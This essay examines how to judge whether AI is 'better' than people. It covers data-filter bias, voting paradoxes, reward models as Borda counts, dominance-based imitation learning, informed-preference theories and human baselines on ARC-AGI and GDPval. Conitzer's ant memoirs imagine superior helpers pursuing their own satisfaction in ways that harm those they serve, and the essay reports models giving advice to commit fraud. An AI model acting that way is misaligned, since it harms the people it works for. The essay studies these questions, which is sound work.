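Vote counts don't show why people voted as they did, and people's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. Oesterling and colleagues therefore fit a simple model to each rater's past labels, which predicts the rater's next label from which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in the text. Comparing these models can show, for example, that two raters weigh the same concept differently, but that could be because they hold different values or because they read the instructions differently. The predictions were more than 80% accurate when the raters were language models, which is an easier test than explaining people.

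### Whose writing a quality filter favours

Developers make some choices about quality before any rater sees an answer. When they filter web pages for quality, they decide whose writing the model will learn from. For GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of web pages. A page scored well if it resembled the first group.

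Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy of this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

The filter also gave higher scores to schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. With other factors held constant, the average score was about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Each effect is small, and all the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. But these factors tend to occur together, so a school in a poor rural area could score well below one in a rich urban area.

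Richer schools may have scored higher because their students wrote better, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality. The filter scored articles from unreliable news sites about as highly as those from reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay topic predicted its scores much better than the marks did. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than Pulitzer-winning novels and non-fiction, and also lower than fan fiction.

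A filter can remove spam and duplicated legal notices without being able to identify a good play. But its developers called the text it kept "high quality", and a model that imitates that text exactly will reproduce the filter's biases. It may write fewer poems, for instance, even though nobody decided that poems are bad. Gururangan and colleagues also mention a study in which applying this filter aggressively made models worse at later tasks, so resemblance to Wikipedia was an unreliable guide even to what developers wanted.

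### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose a developer accepts that people value different things and decides to follow the majority. There may be no majority ranking to follow. Three readers rank three essays, one of which is clear, one original and one funny:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Clear | Original | Funny |
| Omar | Original | Funny | Clear |
| Lena | Funny | Clear | Original |

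Maya and Lena prefer the clear essay to the original essay. Maya and Omar prefer the original essay to the funny one. Omar and Lena prefer the funny essay to the clear one. Each of the three readers is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem.

An AI that starts by writing the clear essay could switch to the funny one, then to the original one, and then back to the clear one. Two of the three readers would call each switch an improvement, even though the AI ends up writing the essay it started with.

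If three readers each ranked three answers at random, majority preferences would form a cycle only once in 18 times. A cycle is impossible if an odd number of readers disagree only about length and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length. In that case, the favourite of the reader with the middle ideal length beats every other answer. This may be fairly common, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in the two collections of chatbot ratings. But cycles become possible again when readers also care about tone and detail and weigh them differently.

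In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule avoids every such problem. Suppose at least two people rank three or more options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of their rankings into one group ranking without cycles. Arrow's theorem says that no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
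- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Groups can still make reasonable decisions, but the theorem means that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce a ranking without cycles. Majority voting on pairs meets the conditions but can produce cycles. The theorem applies only to rankings, which ignore how strongly people feel. Adding up people's scores would take that into account, but only if everyone used the scale in the same way.

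### Preference training as an election

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle and has to combine the raters' conflicting votes into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference training does this by Borda count, a voting rule in which each option earns points for its place in every voter's ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none.

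Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. A majority of 60 to 40 prefers A to B. But the Borda scores are

- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

so B wins. An answer's Borda score is also the number of votes it would get if all 100 people compared it with each of the other two. That is why the rule is relevant to the Bradley-Terry model, which learns from comparisons. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, training settles on scores *r̂* for which

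Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) = Σ_b 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r̂*(*a*) − *r̂*(*b*))))

for every answer *a*, ignoring a small term that developers may add to keep the scores finite. The left side counts *a*'s actual wins against the other answers, and the right side counts the wins that the model predicts. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by actual wins. In the example, the model gets the totals right and the individual comparisons wrong:

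| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

A language model that simply maximised this reward would always write B, although most people prefer A. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last. But the outcome depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The Borda count therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two.

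The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. In practice, developers choose which answers to show raters. In this example, a developer who rarely showed raters C would end up with a model that writes A. The choice of comparisons can therefore determine which answer counts as better, even if nobody intended it to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who like A best pretended to like B least, A would win with a score of 120, against 100 for C and 80 for B.

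Comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and costs everyone else 1 point. Including it then benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would prefer the answer without it. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if strong preferences get more weight, a few people with extreme views could decide what everyone else gets.

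Similar problems arise when raters have different instructions. In one public dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of ratings and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model. The combined model was also slightly worse than the helpfulness model at identifying helpful answers. More ratings of the same two kinds would not give the model information about which instructions a rater had followed.

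A reward model also tends to hide disagreement between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed. This was true even of models trained on every individual vote, not just the majority's choice.

### "Better" needs a chosen measure

Where people want different things, "better than every source" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the quality measure. Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, and each group writes the kind it likes to read. A model that has learned from all of them could write in either of two ways:

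| | Readers who want short answers satisfied | Readers who want long answers satisfied | All readers satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Temperature near zero | 100% | 0% | 60% |

People who care about the average will say that the low temperature improved the model, while those who care about the worse-served group will say that it made the model useless to 40% of people. On the average measure, the model does no better than a person who always writes short answers.

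Low-temperature sampling helped in chess by removing blunders, but when people disagree about what counts as better, there are no mistakes to remove. Sampling this way gives the largest group the answer it wants, and the minority might reasonably prefer a model that reproduces everyone's answers in their original proportions.

The same choice arises for AI as a whole. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of human-level AI depends on someone's view of what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for instance, describes systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", a standard that gives no weight to unpaid care of a sick parent. A system that met this standard could still fail the test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an ordinary American home and makes coffee.

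Published tests don't always make clear what counts as better. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 tests of language models, more than half of which used a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure or gave none.

### Where people mostly agree

However, people agree about many things, so "better" often has a clear enough meaning. The studies of disagreement support this. About 80% of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs had no sizeable second group of answers. Raters held strong and opposite preferences in only 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2. In the medical data, differences in the physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts.

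Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because an answer counts as borderline when physicians' verdicts on it are mixed. But the pattern remained, though weaker, when the researchers measured an answer's quality without using the verdicts on the criterion being judged.

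Social differences between raters don't always matter. According to Xu and Jurgens, raters' gender, race and politics often affect their judgements of offensive language, but their backgrounds don't consistently explain disagreements about how similar two words are.

Some of these figures overstate how much people agree. In 94% of the medical cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, and two people can easily agree by chance. If 30% of all physicians would reject an answer, two picked at random will still agree about it 58% of the time. People who agree can also all be wrong, as when they share a misconception.

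People agree on what counts as better for much of the work they give AI. Nearly everyone wants code that runs and translations that don't reverse the meaning, so an AI that makes fewer such errors is better by any measure they are likely to choose. It is harder for people to agree on which of two accurate, fluent translations is better, and they have to compare translations like these to decide whether an AI is better than the best human translator.

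## Standards of improvement that allow for disagreement

People who want different things can still agree that one output is better than another. A passenger who cares about speed and a passenger who cares about comfort will both prefer a car journey that is faster and smoother. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define when a system is better than the people it learned from, without deciding whose preferences count.

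### Better on every feature

Suppose three people and an automated system drive the same route. Someone records how many minutes each trip takes and how uncomfortable the passenger is, on a scale where lower is better. The last two columns below show the sum of the two numbers, first with equal weights and then with each minute counting as much as three points of discomfort.

| | Minutes | Discomfort | Total, equal weights | Total, time weighted three to one |
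|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 10 | 4 | 14 | 34 |
| Second driver | 14 | 2 | 16 | 44 |
| Third driver | 12 | 3 | 15 | 39 |
| System | 11 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 35.5 |

The system beats all three drivers with equal weights, but loses to the first with the extra weight on time. It beats all three only for people who think a minute is worth between a sixth of a point and one and a half points of discomfort.

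The system is both faster and smoother than the third driver, so it dominates that driver, and the comparison doesn't depend on the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If *f*ₖ is the system's value on feature *k*, *f̃*ₖ is the person's, and *w*ₖ is the weight that someone gives the feature, the system's total minus the person's is

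Σₖ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f̃*ₖ)

If the system is at least as good on every feature, no term in this sum is positive, so the system's total can't be higher, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this holds even if every demonstrator has different weights. But if the system is worse on even one feature, someone who cares only about that feature will prefer the person.

A system that took 9.5 minutes with a discomfort of 1.9 would dominate all three drivers. Dominating them all requires beating the fastest driver's time and the smoothest driver's comfort on the same trip, which makes it a demanding standard, much like Cunningham's comparison with the best person on each question.

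Ziebart and colleagues therefore also measure partial success by the share of human demonstrations that a system dominates. The first system dominates a third of them, and the faster system dominates all of them. By comparison, none of the three drivers dominates either of the others.

### Training a system to dominate people

That share is a poor guide for training, because a system that misses by a second and one that misses by an hour both count as failures. Ziebart and colleagues instead use subdominance, which measures how far a system is from dominating a demonstration by some margin. For feature *k*, it is

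max(0, αₖ(*f*ₖ − *f̃*ₖ) + βₖ)

where αₖ sets how heavily a shortfall on that feature counts and βₖ sets the margin. Adding these amounts over the features gives the subdominance for one demonstration. Another version takes only the largest of them.

With every α at 1 and no margin, the system's subdominance is 1 against the first driver because it is a minute slower, 0.5 against the second because it is half a point less comfortable, and 0 against the third. With a margin of 1 on each feature, the figures rise to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The third is no longer 0 because the system beats that driver on comfort by only half a point, which is less than the margin. The margin is meant to make the system more likely to dominate people whose demonstrations it has not seen.

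Ziebart and colleagues prove that subdominance without a margin also equals the largest loss a critic could give the system against a given driver by choosing any weights from zero up to the α values. Against the first driver, the critic would put a weight of 1 on time and 0 on comfort, and the system would lose by 1.

The training method fixes each β at 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Given a current set of weights on the features, find the behaviour with the lowest total cost.
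2. For each feature, find the demonstrations that this behaviour does not beat by the full margin.
3. Adjust each α. If the behaviour is mostly ahead of those demonstrations, raise α, which shrinks the margin that the system needs. If it is mostly behind, lower α.
4. Raise the weights of the features on which the behaviour falls short, so that the next behaviour does better on them.

Suppose a fourth driver takes 25 minutes and has a discomfort of 9. The average trip worsens from 12 minutes and a discomfort of 3 to about 15 minutes and 4.5, so a learner that aims for the average will get worse. The fourth driver makes no difference to the new method, because the system already beats her by far more than the margin. The method can therefore ignore bad demonstrations without anyone labeling them.

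The number of demonstrations still within the margin also gives a guarantee about new people. If *S* of *N* training demonstrations are within it on at least one feature, the system will on average dominate at least 1 − *S*/*N* of new demonstrations from the same population. If 30 of 200 demonstrations are within the margin, for example, that is at least 85%. The guarantee doesn't cover a different population, such as ambulance drivers.

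### Cursors, predictions and a lunar lander

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a target. Twenty people each did this 300 times. The researchers measured six features: the cursor's distance from the target, its speed and its acceleration, each along the direct line to the target and at right angles to it. The behaviour the method learned dominated 78% of the demonstrations set aside for testing. For an older method, which treats people's departures from the ideal as random noise, the figure was 50%, rising to 72% after the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data.

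The new method also got gradually worse when the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data, because it lost examples of how people in the test behaved. Its task was also easy in one respect, since a computer that moves the cursor in a perfectly straight line automatically beats people on all three sideways features.

In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) applied the same idea to predictions about people. There are several ways to measure whether such predictions treat two groups equally, such as comparing how often each group gets a favourable prediction, how often people in each group with the same true outcome get one, or how often the predictions for each group are right. In general, predictions can't do perfectly on every measure, so most methods need someone to decide how much each one matters. Memarrast and colleagues instead try to beat existing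 decisions on all the measures at once.

They used two public datasets, one about who earns more than $50,000 a year and one about which defendants reoffend. For each, they had an existing program produce 50 sets of decisions to stand in for human ones, once from accurate data and once after randomly changing 20% of the outcomes and group memberships. The new method beat 96% to 100% of the sets on accuracy and all three fairness measures. The best of five other methods beat only 42% of the sets on the accurate income data, but two of the five beat every set on the accurate reoffending data.

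This is weak evidence about people, since no person made any of the decisions. Doing better than those decisions also doesn't make the new method's decisions good, and it still got more than a third of its predictions about reoffending wrong. *Superhuman Fairness* nonetheless argues that frequently outperforming people on all the relevant measures may be enough to justify replacing them. People who disagree about fairness would probably also disagree about which measures are relevant.

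*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions look for a good enough option rather than the best one. A beginner at a video game may be content with any landing that doesn't destroy the spacecraft. If her own landing was acceptable to her, then a landing that is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one must be acceptable too. The AI learning from her doesn't need to know the minimum she would accept.

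Shah and colleagues used subdominance as the penalty in reinforcement learning and tested this method on five simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from partly trained programs. The table shows how often each learner dominated a demonstration, compared with how often one demonstration dominated another. A score of 1 means the learner dominated demonstrations as often as a typical demonstrator did. GAIL trains a learner until another program can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'. T-REX, described earlier, infers a goal from ranked demonstrations.

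| Task | Subdominance method | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2.64 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopping robot | 1.63 | 6.40 | 0.00 |
| Running robot | 1.93 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| Walking robot | 1.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GAIL did best on two tasks but never dominated a demonstration on two others. T-REX almost never dominated a demonstration, even when it did the task well. For example, it kept the pole upright nearly perfectly but moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had. A learner that optimizes a single score can get worse at anything the score omits or gives little weight.

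In a further test, human beginners landed the spacecraft using a game controller. The subdominance method scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the beginners and less than zero for every other method. However, the best human landing scored 303, and four variants of the subdominance method scored between 6 and −487. So the method can beat the average beginner, but not reliably.

### Where dominance gives no answer

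In slides about their work, Ziebart and colleagues show that fewer behaviours dominate everyone as demonstrations accumulate, and that there may eventually be none. If a reckless driver makes the trip in nine minutes with a discomfort of 8, the system that took 9.5 minutes no longer dominates everyone, although few passengers would choose the reckless driver.

Dominating people also gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose a system beats 90% of people on each feature, and performance on each feature is independent of performance on the others. The system then dominates 81% of people when there are two features, 35% when there are ten and 12% when there are twenty. These figures are lower when the features conflict, as speed and comfort often do.

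So whoever lists the features strongly influences the result. A developer who wants to claim an improvement can leave out a feature on which the system does badly. Even an honest list may be incomplete. The system that took 9.5 minutes might save time by passing too close to cyclists, and a record of minutes and passenger discomfort would not show it. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "oblivious" to any kind of fairness outside its list.

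Dominance also requires people to agree on which direction is better for each feature. Everyone prefers a shorter trip to a longer one, other things being equal, but not everyone prefers a shorter answer. If a developer counted both length and brevity as features, no answer could dominate one of a different length. Dominance therefore helps when people weigh the same features differently, but not when they disagree about whether a change is an improvement.

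### Weaker standards

Dominance often leaves comparisons undecided, so it is useful to apply weaker standards to the same cases. Suppose the three drivers also have different preferences as passengers. The first gives a minute three times the weight of a point of discomfort, the second does the reverse, and the third weights them equally.

In a second example, a café owner wants to know whether she can end her lease early, and three lawyers and an AI each write her a memo. Priya's is one page, Daniel's is twelve pages and cites every relevant case, and Ruth's is four pages of practical advice. The AI's memo is three pages and clear, but it relies on a case that a higher court has since overruled. None of the lawyers has noticed this. Priya and Ruth like the AI's memo better than their own, while Daniel thinks it has too few citations.

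| Standard | Driving system (11 minutes, discomfort 2.5) | AI memo |
|---|---|---|
| It dominates everyone's work | No | No |
| Each person prefers it to their own work | No | No |
| A majority prefers it | Yes | Yes |
| An expert panel gives it the highest score | Depends on the weights | Probably not |
| It is good enough for each person | Yes | Yes, until someone checks the case |
| People would endorse it if better informed | Possibly | No |

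**Each person prefers it to their own work.** This standard needs no list of features and lets each person judge by their own values. It is also easier to meet than dominance. A system that took 10.2 minutes with a discomfort of 2.5 would satisfy all three drivers, because the first would give up 12 seconds for a much smoother trip. The actual system fails because that driver would have to give up a minute. But the standard depends on how good people's own work is. A firm could meet it by asking only its worst lawyers, and people may also be too fond of their own writing or too critical of it.

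**A majority prefers it.** If the three drivers vote as passengers, the system beats the first driver two votes to one and the others unanimously. Majority voting counts everyone equally, and one stubborn person can't block a change that everyone else wants. However, it doesn't account for how much the minority loses. If Daniel has to argue the case in court, a memo without the citations may be useless to him, while Priya and Ruth find it only a little more pleasant to read. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did with the three essays.

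**An expert panel scores it.** Experts can catch mistakes that other people miss. A panel of property lawyers would probably look up the overruled case, and a written rubric would make them mark the mistake the same way. The rubric also lets outsiders see what the panel valued. But someone has to decide how many marks each item is worth, and that choice can determine the result. A panel that scored the drivers with equal weights would choose the system, while one that gave time three times the weight would choose the first driver. Experts can also share a blind spot, as the commentators did when AlphaGo played its 37th move.

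**It is good enough for each person.** Suppose the first driver accepts any trip of up to 12 minutes, the second accepts any discomfort up to 3, and the third accepts up to 13 minutes and a discomfort of 3.5. The system satisfies all of them, even though the first driver prefers his own driving. This standard is appealing because people with different values can often all be satisfied, and Simon's theory suggests that they often judge their own work this way. But it can't show that one option is better than another when both are good enough. The third driver's trip also satisfies everyone, even though the system dominates it. Poor work can also meet this standard, since people who have only had bad legal advice may be content with a bad memo.

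**People would endorse it if they were better informed.** Priya and Ruth prefer the AI's memo only because they don't know about the overruled case. Perhaps the first driver hurries because he is catching a ferry and has the wrong departure time. If he knew he had five more minutes, he might weigh time and comfort equally, and would then prefer the system. This standard corrects mistakes while leaving people's values alone, so it would correct the judgment of the rater who didn't know the French idiom, but not that of the rater who wanted a literal translation for a novel.

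### What better-informed people would want

Philosophers have developed this last standard in detail. Ideal-observer theories hold, roughly, that one option is better than another if a fully informed, impartial and calm judge would prefer it. Full-information theories apply a similar test to a single life, and hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, traces their appeal to the common thought that people could choose well among their possible lives if they knew what each would be like.

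Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the goal of an advanced AI should come from what people would want under better conditions, not from their present wishes. The LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name illustrates the difference with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without giving him what he wants.

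LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would make this prediction for all of humanity and look for wishes that converge. This allows for disagreement, since people who differ now might agree once they knew more. But they might not, because two people who know everything about poetry may still disagree about rhyme.

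For the memo, a developer can test this standard by telling the lawyers about the overruled case and asking them again. Nobody can ask a person who knows everything, so someone has to predict what that person would say, and the people concerned can't check the prediction.

Even a correct prediction might not settle the matter. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu describes Rosati's argument that the judgements of our fully informed selves have no authority over us. On this argument, a person's ideals about who she wants to be may conflict with her current motives, and adding information to those motives may not settle who she wants to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. Loeb (1995) thinks the problem is deeper. He argues that theories that defer to our fully informed selves appeal to one intuition about motivation and another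 about knowledge, and that no single theory can do justice to both. Roughly, the more a theory changes someone to improve her knowledge, the less reason she has to care about what the changed person wants.

### When the judge lacks the concepts

All these standards assume that people can understand what they are judging, at least after someone explains it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer considers what happens when they can't, because the AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he puts humans in the AI's place, serving ants, and describes several ways this could go in short fictional memoirs.

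In the first, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, and they do both better than any ant. But the ants have no concept of infection and the humans have never studied it, so when the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. If the ants had listed features, they might have included bridges and dead anteaters, and the humans would have dominated the ants on both while the colonies collapsed.

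In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom, and killing an anteater near a colony gives them great satisfaction. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the nests. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. If the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all, but they can't understand what a farm is.

Restricting the humans prevents some disasters but also limits how much they can help. If the humans may only give the ants information, they can say where food is but can't explain a fungus. If they may only take actions the ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug.

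The last memoir is a good test of endorsement by better-informed judges. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. Its members disagree, but it decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood it would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

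People can sometimes judge a result without understanding how it came about. A patient in 1700 could not have judged an explanation of how an antibiotic works, but he could have noticed that he was no longer ill. Similarly, ants with no concept of infection might still be able to tell that a colony had survived. This fails when the visible result is misleading, as when an ant sees a dead anteater and doesn't know where it came from, or when the judge has no view about the result, as with travelling near the speed of light.

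Conitzer also acknowledges that many researchers may have a more modest kind of AI in mind. If people could understand its work after years of study, or with help from other AI systems, they could still have a useful say in what it does. He is not confident that people could understand that much, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its development. He adds that if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, people might be more comfortable leaving a far more intelligent AI to discover them. Without such facts, it is much less clear what the AI should aim for when people can't tell it.

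## Comparing AI with humans across people, tasks and contexts

People can understand most of what today's AI systems produce, so researchers can compare it directly with human work. They measure how well a group of people does a task, which gives them a human baseline, and compare the AI's score with it. Whether the AI beats the baseline depends on who the people were, which tasks they did, and how much time, money and help the people and the AI each had.

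### One test, two human levels

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. According to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the foundation's leaderboard lists a human score of 100%, while another of the foundation's pages gives average human performance as 60%.

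The foundation paid 407 volunteers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute test session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the foundation threw out every puzzle that fewer than two of them solved. This selection guarantees the 100% figure, because a puzzle that nobody solved would not be in the test.

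The 100% isn't any one person's score either. If ten people each had a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, 99% of the puzzles would have at least two solvers. By Cunningham's four standards, 60% is the average person's score, and 100% is close to the score of the best person on each question. Luck also helps, because if only one person in nine could solve a puzzle, two or more of nine testers would still solve it 26% of the time.

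The human score for the first version of the test is easy to misread. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried its private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, together solving every one. The leaderboard uses the 98% as the human score for that version. Comparing it with the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 suggests that the new puzzles are easier for people, but the designers made them harder. The two testers were also not necessarily typical. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that online workers averaged 64% on one public set of the older puzzles, although 98.8% of all the public puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten workers who tried each.

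Even the average human score depends on which puzzles are included. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75% of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The LessWrong post argues that easy practice puzzles raise that figure, and that the average was 53% or lower on the puzzles used to rank AI systems. It also argues that people had good reason to skip difficult puzzles, because they had only 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution.

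ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, includes these scores:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Above 53% | Above 60% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | Yes | No | No |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 49.3% | No | No | No |

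Even Claude Haiku 5.5 beats the 60% human baseline, but no model beats the 100% baseline. We can't tell from these tests whether GPT-6.2 beats the best individual, because each volunteer tried only about 33 grids and nobody attempted the whole set.

In *ARCANA* (2026), a newer test of reasoning by analogy, human participants averaged 69%, but 96% of the tasks were each solved by at least two of them. One of the remaining tasks drew on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. If a second participant had known it, the 96% figure would have been higher.

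### What an average over jobs hides

ARC puzzles are deliberately unlike anything people do for a living. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, consists of realistic work in 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain the procedure:

1. A professional, with 14 years of experience on average, writes up a task from real work and supplies a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides.
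2. An AI model gets the same request and the same files.
3. Other professionals in that occupation see both results without labels and rank them, which takes over an hour per comparison.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, did as well as the human professional or better in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure counts ties in the model's favour, so the professional won outright 52.4% of the time. (The paper also says that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit the 47.6%.)

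The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, for example when Grok referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

A model with an overall figure near 50% may be about as good as professionals in every occupation, or it may do well in some and badly in others. For example, a model that wins 70% of comparisons in 30 occupations and 5% in the other 14 averages 49%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models were close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model usually lost in some other fields. But each occupation had only five tasks, so one odd task can change an occupation's result a good deal. Branford and Kraft mention an experiment with other tests in which an average concealed weak results on subjects with few questions.

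The average also counts all losses equally. OpenAI had more experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of its losing results catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and about another 26% unfit for use. Most often they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5 should have won. If a model loses 60% of comparisons and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, about one piece of work in 55 is catastrophic. Nobody checked how often the professionals' own work was catastrophic, so these figures can't show which side is safer.

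The choice of tasks favoured the models in one way, because each request spelled out what the user wanted and where to find the data. A new employee often has to work that out. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours.

All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results in knowledge work. But "state of the art" means better than other models, which doesn't show that the model is better than human professionals.

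### Time, money and tools

A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 GDPval tasks, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But someone has to check the model's work, and redo it if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time an expert needs to review the result, *H* the time the expert would need to do the job, and *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work is better than the expert's. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 and *w* is 39%, so the total is about 360 minutes. That is 12% faster than working without the model, not 90 times as fast. GPT-4o, with a *w* of 12.5%, would have made the expert slower. A model saves time in this calculation only if *w* is above roughly 28%, because below that the reviewing takes longer than the model saves. The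 calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

Taking cost into account can also reverse the result of a comparison between AI and humans. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first set of ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time an AI passed the nominal human baseline, and they put the cost at $20,000 per puzzle.

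The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short turn-based games with no instructions. How an AI's cost on these games compares with a person's depends on how the person's cost is counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the pay at $12.78 for each game a person attempted, before bonuses, but the cost at only 0.067 cents if one counts just the energy the person's brain used, at electricity prices. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. Even if that run had covered all 135 games in the series, it would have cost $139 a game, about 11 times the pay or 200,000 times the cost of the energy.

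The same page gives two scores for Astra, each from a different harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score.

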